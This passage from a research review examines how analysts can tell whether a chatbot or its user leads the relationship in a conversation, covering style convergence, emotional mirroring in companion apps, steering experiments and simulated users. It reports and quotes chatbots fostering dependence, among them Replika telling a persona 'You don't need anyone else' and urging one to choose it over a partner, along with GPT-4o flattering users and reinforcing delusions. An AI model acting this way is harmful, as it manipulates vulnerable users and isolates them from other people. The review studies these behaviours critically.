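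Wikipedia administrators habitually adapted their language more than ordinary editors did, so anyone who compared the two groups at a single moment would have wrongly concluded that the administrators had less power. Language models may also adapt heavily by habit, whoever is in charge, which is another reason to be cautious about inferring power from adaptation.

Even a perfect measure of who controls the style of a conversation wouldn't show who controls its relational frame, because style is only how messages are worded. Suppose a user types in lower case without punctuation and asks for a packing list. The chatbot replies, "ok but first tell me who ur going with, i get jealous". It has copied the user's spelling while trying to make the relationship romantic. If it had replied with a list in formal English, it would have scored lower for matching but accepted the user's frame. Similarly,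 a salesperson who copies a customer's way of talking may be trying to control the conversation.

*Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of delusions associated with AI, also distinguishes repeating someone's words and sentence structures from building up a shared understanding. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 conference paper on 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, found that meaning converged in about 77% of cases while language diverged in about 57%, so the two can move in opposite directions. The abstract calls accommodation "AI-led", which could mean either that the AI adapted more or that users followed it. Shared meaning is more closely related to the relational frame than shared style is, but a person and a chatbot can also agree about a tax rule without changing their relationship.

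When a chatbot adapts its language to a user more than the user adapts to it, this seems to be weak evidence that the chatbot has less power. Message length and the way models learn can explain much of the difference in how much each side adapts. The available studies don't rule out some effect of power, though, because none of them varied how much power a chatbot had over a real user.

### Results that would decide it

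Wikipedia's elections suggest an experiment that changes who has power but keeps the speakers the same. An assistant could handle refund requests in two versions. In one, it drafts a claim and the user decides whether to send it. In the other, the assistant decides whether to grant the refund. Its messages would be of similar length in both versions. If the assistant converged less when it made the decision, and users converged more, then convergence would track power between people and chatbots. If neither score changed, we could not use assistants' greater convergence to tell who is weaker.

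A positive result would still be about power over a refund. To connect style to the frame, researchers would have to vary the style matching and hold the bids constant. For example, an assistant could ask every user to talk about their feelings before it drafts an email, matching the style of half of them and using a neutral style with the rest. Coders who saw only the users' turns could then judge how often people accepted the bid and whether they later wrote as if the relationship had changed.

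If people accepted more of these bids from the assistant that matched their style, convergence would be a way to gain control of the frame, and a high coordination score would be a reason to look more closely at what the assistant was proposing. If matching made no difference, analysts could ignore style when judging who controls the frame. The experiment with Kagami suggests that obvious or erratic matching may instead put people off and make them less willing to accept what the chatbot proposes.

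## Affection and emotional matching in companion apps

A chatbot can match the emotion in a user's messages as well as their wording. Suppose a companion chatbot writes, "I missed you so much." If the user has just written the same thing, the reply matches the user's affection. If the user wrote "Nice to be back", the reply is more affectionate than the user's message. If the user asked for the capital of Peru, the reply introduces affection the user hadn't expressed.

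A companion can mirror, amplify or initiate affection, and the same reply can do any of these, depending on what the user said before it. The three patterns affect the relational frame differently. A companion that mirrors affection takes up the user's bid, one that amplifies it takes up the bid and adds another, and one that initiates it makes a bid of its own.

### Coding a feeling from consecutive turns

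To code a feeling such as affection, coders first rate how strongly each turn shows it, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). They then compare every turn rated 1 or more with the other party's earlier turns:

Initiation = the other party has not shown the feeling in any earlier turn

Amplification = the turn shows the feeling more strongly than the other party's most recent turn that showed it

Mirroring = the turn shows the feeling as strongly as that earlier turn, or less strongly

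The rule covers users' turns too, since either party can express affection first. It includes messages before the latest one because people change the subject. If a user writes "love you", then asks what to cook, and the companion answers "Pasta. Love you too", the companion is mirroring the user's earlier message.

In Sam's transcript, the codes for distress and affection are:

| Turn | Words | Feeling and strength | Code |
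|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | "Rough day." | distress, 1 | initiation |
| A1 | "We'll get through this together." | affection, 1 | initiation |
| U2 | "She moved my deadline again." | distress, 1 | initiation |
| A2 | "That hurts." | distress, 2 | amplification |
| A3 | "love" | affection, 2 | initiation |
| U4 | "Bad, honestly." | distress, 2 | mirroring |
| U4 | "You get me." | affection, 1 | mirroring |
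| A4 | "I do. Look how far we've come." | affection, 2 | amplification |

Sam introduced the distress and the chatbot the affection. A program that checked only whether both were emotional would classify them as well matched and miss who introduced each emotion.

The rule gives misleading results when affection is a normal response to distress. If a user writes "My dog died" and the chatbot replies "I'm so sorry, sweetheart", the affection counts as initiation, although a kind neighbour might say the same. Coders should therefore count comforting replies separately. A1 would count as a comforting reply, but A3 probably wouldn't, because Sam had just asked for an email.

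Chatbots can also initiate unpleasant feelings. One user had told his companion only that he was tired, so the companion was initiating fear when it asked whether he would leave once his life improved.

### Screenshots from Reddit

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of emotional matching, uses screenshots of chats. They come from 107,033 images that people posted between January 2022 and December 2023 in Reddit communities about apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Chai. Of these images, 39,554 showed chats. An AI model that can read images extracted 216,345 conversation turns from them, with about 90% accuracy in a check of 200 screenshots. The median conversation had only five turns.

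A classifier trained on Reddit comments then scored each turn from 0 to 1 for a range of emotions, and the researchers analysed eight of those emotions. The middle column below shows how much the chatbot's score rose, on average, for each one-point rise in the score of the user's preceding message.

| Emotion | Rise in the chatbot's score | Who scored higher on average |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.33 | chatbot |
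| Love | 0.31 | no significant difference |
| Optimism | 0.19 | chatbot |
| Sadness | 0.17 | chatbot |
| Disgust | 0.12 | user |
| Anger | 0.11 | user |
| Fear | 0.09 | no significant difference |
| Surprise | 0.07 | no significant difference |

The chatbots' emotions loosely tracked their users' emotions. The match was closer than for randomly paired users and chatbots, though some of that probably comes from sharing a scene, since both sides of a birthday party are likely to be cheerful. The average similarity between a user's emotions and the chatbot's was 0.46, which Chu and colleagues compared with zero. That test shows very little, because the similarity is calculated from scores that can't be negative and so can't be negative itself. Almost any set of conversations would have passed.

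The paper also concludes that chatbots amplify users' emotions. Its evidence is that after a user's message scored above 0.5 for an emotion, the chatbot's reply scored higher for that emotion than chatbots' replies usually did. This shows that chatbots react to users' emotions, but amplification means expressing an emotion more strongly than the user did, and the paper doesn't test for that. Comparing the user's score with the chatbot's wouldn't test it either, because the scores measure how confident the classifier is that an emotion is present rather than how strong it is, so a plain "I'm happy" could score higher than an incoherent paragraph expressing much greater joy.

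The paper's most useful test of who initiates an emotion is in its limitations section. Chu and colleagues checked whether the user's or the chatbot's score for each emotion passed 0.5 first in each conversation, and users led for seven of the eight emotions. They take this to mean that users typically set the tone, but say longer conversations might differ.

Their counts for sexual content are less one-sided. At the first turn, 674 users and 383 chatbots passed the threshold. At the second turn the figures were 295 and 458, and over the first four turns the totals were almost equal, at 1,268 and 1,262. Equal totals don't mean equal initiation, because some of the chatbots' later messages may have been replies to users' earlier ones. Still, their statement that users "overwhelmingly" initiate harmful content, a category that includes sexual messages, is too strong.

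### Terse users and affectionate chatbots

Chu and colleagues also looked for the words that most distinguished users from chatbots. Users' words included "ok", "bro" and "wtf", while chatbots' included "smile", "love" and "smirk". Because the method selects the words that differ most, it makes the contrast look starker than it is in an ordinary exchange. Words like "smirk" also come from role-play, where characters often narrate their own gestures.

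Chatbots used more affectionate words than users did, but this does not necessarily mean they expressed more feeling. Their average score for love did not differ significantly from users'. The topics also overlapped almost completely, and users' messages included "baby", "kiss" and "what are you wearing". If a user types "kiss me" and the chatbot answers with fifty words of blushing and hand-holding, the chatbot is far more effusive but is still following the user's lead.

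### What people choose to share

People post screenshots because something in them is funny, shocking or touching, so the posted conversations are unlikely to resemble everyday chats with a companion. Chu and colleagues found that 27% of the conversations contained extremely harmful content, and that humour was the most common theme in other members' replies to such posts.

Cropping is an even bigger problem for measuring initiation. Someone might post a chatbot's declaration of love because it seemed to come from nowhere, but leave out the earlier messages that prompted it. The rule above would then code a mirrored feeling as initiated. Cropping could also hide messages in which the chatbot expressed affection first, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

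Donated chat histories reduce both problems. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations that Replika and Character.AI users had donated to an earlier project, and excluded people who had given only screenshots. Chatbots averaged 38 words per turn and users 20.5, so users' brevity is not just a product of what people post on Reddit.

After removing transcripts that consisted only of role-play, the team had 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Annotators looked for signs of emotional overreliance in 12,726 user turns and found at least one sign in 9.8% of them. One code, emotional contagion, covers cases where the chatbot's feelings spread to the user, such as when users say it made them nervous or tearful. It appeared in 32 turns, or about 0.25%, across nine transcripts. That rate is low, but it counts only people who put the effect into words.

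Treating the chatbot as a real companion was a much more common code, occurring in 58 transcripts. One user asked a chatbot to talk about its "life as a spy", which is a bid by the user. Nguyen and colleagues coded users' reliance but not chatbots' feelings, so they can't say how often the chatbots initiated affection. Their data also have a selection bias, since only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to donate their chat histories. That is still less selective than picking out the strangest five turns of a chat history.

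### Replika with simulated users

Researchers who simulate the user can keep every turn of the conversation. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) created nine personas. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, with one man and one woman for each condition. The ninth was an incel, a man from an online subculture that blames women for its members' lack of relationships. A clinical psychologist reviewed the persona descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the personas' messages, and a checking program sent back any that didn't fit the character.

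The researchers opened paid Replika accounts for the personas and set them to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. Each persona first had 40 getting-to-know-you exchanges with Replika, because the app may treat a new account differently from an established one. The persona then went through nine scenarios of up to 15 turns. Four were specific to its type, such as skipping meals for the eating-disorder personas, and five were common to all, such as infidelity or sharing bank details. The study used 25 different scenarios and produced 1,674 pairs of messages.

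An emotion classifier then assigned each message its most likely emotion. It labeled 39.8% of Replika's messages as curiosity and 20.7% as caring, while the personas' messages were most often neutral (19.4%) or approving (17.1%). On these figures, Replika's messages mostly expressed different emotions from the personas'. But when Juneja and Lomidze had GPT-5 sort the replies by type, 90.9% fell under "supportive reinforcement and mirroring". Both results can hold because a reply can echo what someone believes without showing the same emotion. The category combines mirroring with every other kind of support, so it can't be used to separate the patterns defined above.

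The set-up probably encouraged some of the companions' curiosity and caring. In the opening exchanges, the personas had instructions to talk about their own lives and not to ask questions, which left the asking to the companion. Later they described self-harm and flashbacks, and caring is an obvious response to those. They also wrote 34 words per message, far more than the real users in the donated transcripts did.

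When the researchers put the same personas through the same scenarios on Character.AI, its replies were most often neutral (46.9%), followed by caring (15.1%). Replika's heavy use of curiosity therefore seems to come partly from the product, not only from the personas.

### What girlfriend mode had already fixed

The researchers had set their Replika accounts to boyfriend or girlfriend mode, so the relationship was romantic before any persona sent a message. If Replika called a persona "sweetheart" before the persona had shown affection, coders applying the rule would record it as initiation, even though Replika was only acting on the researchers' setting. Coders should treat the setting as a bid by whoever selected it, just as they would treat a request for a pet name. The researchers had no accounts in friend mode, so there is no way to tell how much of the caring came from the setting.

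Replika sometimes went beyond the mode the user had selected, and those replies are bids by the chatbot. In one infidelity scenario, a persona was afraid of making a big mistake, and Replika replied, "What if choosing me could lead to something better?" A user who selects girlfriend mode has not asked for a girlfriend who competes with a real partner. Replika also told a depressed persona, "You don't need anyone else." These replies came from a minority of cases. For instance, GPT-5 judged 12.5% of the replies in the infidelity scenarios harmful.

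### How far style follows the product

Companion apps offer a choice of relationship before the first chat. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of five such apps, quotes HiWaifu's app-store description, which offers a "Friend, Romantic Partner, Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". OpenAI, by contrast, markets ChatGPT mainly as an assistant. If the product determined the relational frame, companion-app users and ChatGPT users should describe very different relationships.

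In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. Participants ranked 16 roles by how well each fitted the way they treated the chatbot, with 16 as the highest rank.

| Role | Average rank for ChatGPT | Average rank for Replika |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
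| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

Replika users also reported much more love for their chatbot than ChatGPT users did (6.6 compared with 2.4), but about the same trust in its performance. The chatbots' roles overlapped, too. Users ranked Replika equally highly as an assistant and as a partner, and in interviews some people described using ChatGPT as an emotional confidant.

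The two products may attract different people rather than cause these differences. Replika users were also more inclined to see human qualities in technology and reported more depression. Manoli and colleagues asked people about their relationships and did not examine transcripts, so their results provide little evidence of how affectionately either chatbot writes.

Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, come a little closer to measuring style by comparing chatbots' roles instead of products. They extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with chatbots from posts in seven Reddit communities and sorted them into ten roles. Romance featured in 34% of interactions with "soulmates" and 30% with "romantic partners", while exchanges of knowledge made up 49% for "philosophers" and 40% for "coaches". Support was the most common type of interaction overall.

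This pattern is partly circular because the same language model read each description, named the role, and classified the type of conversation. A description of a kiss would probably lead it to choose "romantic partner" and then "romance". The figures show that people's accounts of these roles are coherent, but they don't show that a role makes a chatbot write in a certain way.

People's reasons for using a chatbot also don't reliably predict what happens in their conversations. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, and only 11.8% named companionship as their main purpose. But 237 of them donated chat histories, and 68% of those sessions included romantic or intimate role-play. The chatbots may have steered people towards romance, but it is equally possible that people who wanted entertainment picked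 a romantic character and started a love story. The study counted topics and did not record who raised them.

### Carnegie Mellon's simulations

A team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying how people become attached to general-purpose chatbots, but it has not yet published evidence from real users' transcripts. Private chats are hard to obtain, so the team is working with court documents from cases of alleged harm and with simulated conversations (Lindahl, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, university news, 17 November 2026).

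The same month, members of the team published *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026). They had language models play both user and assistant in 23,400 simulated conversations and recorded how often each side treated itself or the other as having a mind, as a user does by asking "What do you think?" The study raises the same question of whether a more expressive chatbot changes the user, though it didn't measure affection.

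In these simulations, users hardly changed how they treated the assistant when it presented itself differently. When the researchers told the assistant to put the user's comfort first and go along with the user, the share of its messages that presented it as having a mind rose by 15 percentage points, but the share of users' messages that treated it as having one rose by only 1 point, which was not significant. Assistants also followed users more than users followed assistants. Assistants were 10.9 points more likely to present themselves as having a mind after a user had treated them that way, while users were only 2.1 points more likely to treat an assistant as having a mind after it had presented itself that way. Some of that gap comes from ordinary questions and answers, such as when a user asks "What do you think?" and the assistant's reply begins "I think".

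Real people may be easier to influence than simulated ones. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the human participants, and they warn that their own results may underestimate the assistant's effect.

### Whether an affectionate style amounts to leading

Using more affectionate language does not by itself show that a chatbot is leading the relationship. In the Reddit screenshots, chatbots used more loving language than users, but users were usually the first to show strong emotion. In companion apps, the user or the company has often made the relationship romantic before the chat begins, so much of the affection that follows may just be the service the app offers.

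Affection becomes a way of leading when it introduces closeness that the user had not requested and the settings did not specify, and the user accepts it in later turns. Replika's suggestion that a persona might choose it over a partner meets the first condition. To check the second, researchers would need to code both sides of whole conversations with real users for initiation, which none of these studies has done.

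A chatbot can also try to change the relationship by becoming less affectionate. One Reddit user in Agarwal and colleagues' data described cosy chats with a companion called Riku, full of hugs and goodnight kisses. When the user shared some good news, Riku replied that the user also needed to meet people and tell them about it, which shocked the user. This was probably among Riku's least affectionate replies, but it was a clearer attempt to redefine the relationship than another goodnight kiss would have been.

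## Separating the assistant's influence from the user's

Coding who showed affection first would not establish whether that affection influenced the other party. Sam might have written "You get me" to any chatbot that answered politely. The chatbot influenced Sam only if Sam would have written something different after a different reply. A transcript records only the reply the chatbot gave, so researchers have to infer what Sam would have written otherwise from patterns across many transcripts, or vary the replies in an experiment.

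### What counts and sequences leave open

The two parties do most things at different rates, and this difference can be mistaken for influence. Suppose a chatbot is affectionate in 60% of its messages and its user in 10%, and neither is influenced by the other. The chatbot will still be affectionate after 60% of the user's affectionate messages, and the user after only 10% of the chatbot's, so the chatbot will seem six times as responsive to affection. Subtracting each party's usual rate gives the right answer, which is zero for both.

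Subtraction doesn't correct for a shared topic, which can make both parties affectionate at the same time, as in the earlier example of romantic and unromantic logs. An instruction to play a devoted girlfriend has a similar effect, and the instruction is often missing from the log.

Longer assistant turns can also distort comparisons between chatbots. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to compare four chatbots based on Meta's Llama models. The odds that people chose a chatbot rose by 57% for every extra 100 characters in its first reply. The most popular chatbots wrote longer replies and were more relationship-seeking, meaning they acted more like a friend than a tool. Without a correction for length, some of the preference for long replies would have looked like a preference for friendliness.

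Users also choose how much they use a chatbot. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, a 2026 paper, summarises a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues. The assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This may be because heavy use makes people lonely or because lonely people chat more.

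Statistical models can account for the order of messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* fits one to the logs of 19 users who had experienced delusions. The model estimates how much each delusional message raises the odds of another and how quickly that effect fades. A user's message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in about 0.5 turns. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but took 0.8 turns to halve, so after about two turns it was larger. The user therefore seems to lead if an analyst looks only at the next reply, while the chatbot seems to lead if the analyst looks further ahead. On average, the largest effect was that of the chatbot's own earlier messages, which roughly tripled the odds of it sending another delusional one. That effect took 2.5 turns to halve.

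This method tests whether one party's past messages help predict the other's next message, beyond what the other's own past messages predict. Passing the test doesn't establish causation, since a falling barometer also helps predict rain without causing it. If a user watched a video about faster-than-light travel and pasted a line from it into the chat, the chatbot might express excitement a few messages before the user did, even though the video had convinced the user. An experiment would provide better evidence, but deliberately encouraging delusions would be unethical. Researchers can vary a chatbot's friendliness because doing so is less dangerous.

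### A crossed design

An experiment to separate the two influences should vary each party's turns while keeping the other's the same. For example, a six-turn history about an email to a boss could be written in four versions, combining plain or affectionate turns from the user with plain or affectionate turns from the assistant, three from each. The user might say "She moved my deadline" in the plain version and "She moved my deadline, and I wanted to tell you first" in the affectionate one. All four versions would have the same facts and number of words.

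Researchers then collect the next message from each party. To get the assistant's, they continue every history with the same neutral user message. Coders who can't see the history judge whether each new message treats the relationship as close. These results are invented:

| User's earlier turns | Assistant's earlier turns | Assistant's next message is close | User's next message is close |
|---|---|---|---|
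| plain | plain | 10% | 5% |
| plain | affectionate | 50% | 15% |
| affectionate | plain | 30% | 40% |
| affectionate | affectionate | 70% | 80% |

The third column shows the user's influence on the assistant. Changing the user's turns from plain to affectionate adds 20 percentage points whether the assistant's earlier turns were plain (10% to 30%) or affectionate (50% to 70%). Making the same change to the assistant's earlier turns adds 40 points. The assistant is therefore influenced more by its own earlier turns than by the user's, and the two effects are additive, with no interaction.

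The last column does show an interaction. An affectionate assistant adds 10 points if the user has been plain and 40 if the user has been affectionate, so the average effect of 25 points describes neither group. Who has more influence also depends on the user. With plain users, the assistant's effect on the user (10 points) is smaller than the user's effect on the assistant (20), but with affectionate users it is 40 points, twice the user's effect on the assistant.

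Estimating a statistical interaction requires a large sample. With 100 conversations in each row, the margin of error would be about 8 points for the 10-point effect and 15 points for the 30-point interaction.

The design is easier to carry out with a model than with a person, because researchers can write the model's side of the earlier conversation but not a real participant's. They could ask half the participants to open with warm remarks, though people who are warm on request may not respond like people who feel that way. The fixed turns also have to make sense after both versions of the other party's turns. For example, Sam's "Bad, honestly" wouldn't make sense after a finished draft of the email.

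### Steering the assistant's half

The best experiment on real people so far varies only the assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector to make a Llama model more or less relationship-seeking. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths, and the participants chatted with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could remember earlier chats.

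People who used a relationship-seeking model rated it 14.5 points closer to a friend, on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, than people who used a relationship-avoiding one. Personal topics added 5.7 points and memory added 3.0. The average user still considered the model more of a tool than a friend. The effect was greatest when the model was moderately relationship-seeking, and the most relationship-seeking version put some people off.

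Users were randomly assigned to models, so self-selection can't explain the 14.5-point difference. But the study didn't control what users wrote, so the difference includes all the effects of the model's style, including how people reacted and how the model responded to those reactions. It also measures what people reported rather than how they wrote.

The researchers chose steering partly because users can't easily change a steered model's manner through what they write. This makes the dose more reliable, but it also removes much of the influence a user would normally have. In an ordinary chat, a user who writes "Less of the best friend act, please" may well get plainer replies.

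### Relational positioning

Researchers running such experiments need a more specific measure of the assistant's stance than warmth. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) scores where a reply places the assistant in the user's life. A score of 0 means the assistant actively points the user towards other people, 3 is neutral, and 6 means the assistant presents itself as the user's only support.

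A warm reply can score at either end of the scale. "I'm so glad you told me. Ring your sister tonight, she'd want to know" would score close to 0, while "I'm so glad you told me. Nobody else would understand" would score close to 6.

Chen used language models as judges and checked that they weren't just measuring warmth. One test used eight pairs of replies that matched in warmth, length and use of pet names but pointed in opposite directions. Another compared curt replies that claimed to be the user's only support with warm ones that sent the user to other people. Judges from two model families, Qwen and DeepSeek, scored the two directions 6 points apart in both tests, the largest gap the scale allows. However, the replies were written as clear examples, which are easy to score.

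Human coders agreed well on extreme replies, with an alpha of 0.82, but in the middle of the scale alpha was close to zero. Some of that contrast arises because alpha compares coders' actual disagreements with those expected by chance, which depend on the range of scores. If two coders differ by one point on half the replies, alpha will be high for a mixture of 0s and 6s and close to zero for a mixture of 2s and 3s. Even so, the difference between a 2 and a 4 on this scale means very little.

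Chen tested whether more context would help two judges agree, using 84 replies with scores from 2 to 4. The judges differed by 1.07 points on average when they saw only the reply, 0.98 when they also saw the user's previous message, and 1.06 when they saw the whole conversation. Neither addition reduced the disagreement significantly. Chen suggests that the meaning of these replies depends on the user's life. "I'm here with you" is harmless to someone with plenty of friends but may encourage dependence in someone who has none, and the conversation may not reveal whether the user has friends. This explanation is plausible, but the judges were language models, and human coders might have made better use of the context. Chen calls the result suggestive.

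The unreliable scores in the middle of the scale also weaken another of Chen's findings. As a user applied more and more emotional pressure, some replies got full marks on a separate measure of secure attachment but still scored 4 for relational positioning. Chen concludes that the attachment measure misses something, but 4 is within the range where human coders couldn't agree.

All four of the chatbot's replies to Sam probably fall in that range too. "We'll get through this together" might score slightly above 3, but no reply mentions other people or claims that only the chatbot understands Sam. A conversation can therefore move from an email to something like a friendship without reaching the part of the scale that works.

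A low score doesn't always mean the reply is good for the user. "Talk to your husband about it" directs the user to someone outside the conversation, even if she has just said that she is afraid of him. A score of 6 doesn't prove that the assistant controls the frame, since the user may have dictated the scored line for a play.

### Two stances that stayed apart

Chen's lock-in experiment tests how long a stance lasts once a conversation has established it. Chen started some conversations with a system prompt that led the assistant to encourage dependence, and others with one that led it to keep boundaries. Chen then replaced both prompts with the same generic one and continued with identical neutral user turns. To measure the stance, Chen copied the conversation, added a neutral test message, scored the reply and discarded the copy, so that measuring couldn't affect what came next.

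The two stances stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. The gap reached its full size after about six turns and didn't grow in conversations of up to 36 turns. Shuffling the earlier turns didn't remove it. When some turns disturbed the stance, deleting them restored it, but continuing the conversation did not.

The neutral turns are identical, so the gap must come from the earlier history, which includes both the user's words and the assistant's. Swapping only the assistant's earlier replies, as in the crossed design, would show how much of the gap those replies account for.

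"Lock-in" also sounds more permanent than the evidence suggests. Neutral turns show what happens if nobody objects. Later disturbances did move the stance, so a user who wrote "Stop talking as if I have no one else" might move it too. The effect also depends on the kind of conversation. Chen found that a stance of dependence could carry over from an existing conversation without any special prompt, but support conversations between people didn't produce that stance because the human supporters kept referring the other person elsewhere. In short tests, a single remark lost about 80% of its effect with each turn. Chen has retracted an early claim that short conversations also settle into separate stable stances.

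Another of Chen's experiments varied the user's messages and the assistant's instructions separately, but did not test every combination. It measured how often a model invented a past for itself, such as a pet or a recent breakup. The model almost never did this when the user's messages pressed for reliance, but it did so in about 40% of turns when the user described a real experience and asked it to respond in kind. Telling the model that it had no past cut the rate from 39% to 1%. Both the user's messages and the assistant's instructions therefore had large effects. There were too few data to tell whether invented pasts make users more dependent.

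The lock-in tests used Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Leading chatbots are much larger, so the 60-point figure may not apply to them, though some persistence is likely because they too base each reply on the conversation so far. A larger model might follow the new prompt more closely, or its developers might have trained it to recover from a bad start. *The Dynamics of Delusion* found that chatbots had a long-lasting influence on themselves, and at least 10 of the 19 people in that study mainly used GPT-4o, which suggests that persistence isn't limited to small models.

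The method in *DelusionEval* (2026) could test this on any model. It gives the model excerpts from real conversations and varies how much of the preceding conversation is included. A further analysis separates the effect of the amount of history from the effect of how often the assistant had already behaved the same way.

### Tests with simulated users

Simulated users let researchers run thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to harm. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro play the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots from 2024. They looked for 14 humanlike behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. All four chatbots showed a similar mix of these behaviours. Relationship-building was the most common category, followed by the use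 of first-person pronouns such as "I". The behaviours were most frequent when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching.

For 9 of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. That is a good reason to test more than one turn, but it doesn't show that chatbots become more humanlike as a conversation goes on. If a behaviour had a 10% chance of occurring in every turn of a five-turn conversation, 76% of its first appearances would still come after the first turn.

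Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a humanlike reply was more likely than usual to be followed by another. They subtracted the base rates, but the pattern could still come from the topic, since a chat about friendship invites such replies throughout. The simulated user made many of the bids. One opening message asked what the chatbot had enjoyed doing as a child, so an answer about childhood would be uptake of the user's bid.

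To check that their measure reflected how people see chatbots, the researchers randomly assigned 1,101 people to a version of Gemini with many of these behaviours or one with few. People rated the first version as more humanlike (4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.25). Like the steering trial, this shows that an assistant's style affects how people see it. Because these conversations had real users, they don't show that the simulated user behaved like a person. In a separate check, people who read some of the simulated conversations rated the simulated user as more humanlike than the chatbots, but these ratings don't show that it reacted as a person would.

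In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit from April 2026, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in conversations with a simulated user. Kimi K2, an open model, played someone drawn to conspiracies or delusions. The researchers ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with each model through the ordinary ChatGPT website and another 14 through the API, the connection that software developers use. Research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful ones, such as pushing back.

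On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, weighted by strength, though GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per turn. GPT-4o was nearly twice as harmful through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 was slightly less harmful there. An earlier benchmark had tested GPT-5 through the API in August and found harmful behaviour about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, but the team's October 2025 results showed roughly the reverse ratio.

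The graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and their overall scores at 0.52. The main results held with each grader, so the large differences are probably real, but small ones may not be.

The audit compares whole conversations, so it can't isolate the assistant's influence. Kimi K2, which simulated the user, wrote each message in response to the last reply. If GPT-4o escalated, the simulated user may have become more agitated, which would have given GPT-4o more to escalate. Sending the same prepared messages to both models would remove this feedback, though some of the messages would no longer fit the replies before them.

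The simulated user wasn't always believable. In one conversation it reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, apparently while typing to ChatGPT the whole time. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't calibrated the simulated user against real conversations.

Some simulations can't separate the two parties' influence. *CompanionSim* (2026) contains 2,240 companion conversations in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both sides, following instructions to aim for a particular behaviour in each conversation. These conversations could help to train or test a classifier, but the simulated user may warm to the chatbot because the instructions called for it.

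### Whether simulated users respond as people do

*PRISM-X* compared people with simulations of the same people. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it go through the same experiment. A language model then scored both parties' messages for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. They estimated how well one party's score predicted the other's next score, after accounting for the other's own previous score.

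| Measure of relationship-seeking | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of users' messages | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Chatbot's score predicting the user's next | 0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| User's score predicting the chatbot's next | 0.139 | −0.084 |

With real people, friendliness on either side predicted more of it on the other, and the link from user to chatbot was almost twice as strong as the reverse. A change of topic could explain some of this, because the chatbots' friendliness didn't vary at random from turn to turn. The simulated users were friendlier from the start, and their friendliness depended mostly on their own previous messages and hardly at all on the chatbot's. When they became friendlier, the chatbot became less friendly.

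GPT-4o's simulated users didn't respond to the chatbot's style, while the people they imitated did. This supports the Carnegie Mellon team's warning that their simulations may underestimate the assistant's effect.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested several in November 2026 with real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Each simulator wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared it with what the real user had written. The table shows how often each pushed back:

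| Who wrote the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Luna's rate of pushback is closer to real users' than Opus's is, but Luna pushes back equally often whether the assistant agrees or disagrees. Opus pushes back too much in both cases, but more when the assistant disagrees, as people do. Opus would be the better choice for a crossed experiment because the experiment measures differences between conditions. But the Claude figures come from only about 200 conversations, and Haiku's results were too uncertain to distinguish it from either Luna or real users.

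Luna mostly objected to statements it seemed to consider false, even when the user had made them. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

Showing Luna examples of real users' replies didn't make it respond to the assistant's stance. Telling it to rely only on what the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored the difference between its responses to challenges and endorsements. But a researcher who tells a simulated user how to react has partly decided the result in advance. Huang also studied disagreements about claims, and a simulator that handles those well might still go along every time the assistant calls it "sweetheart".

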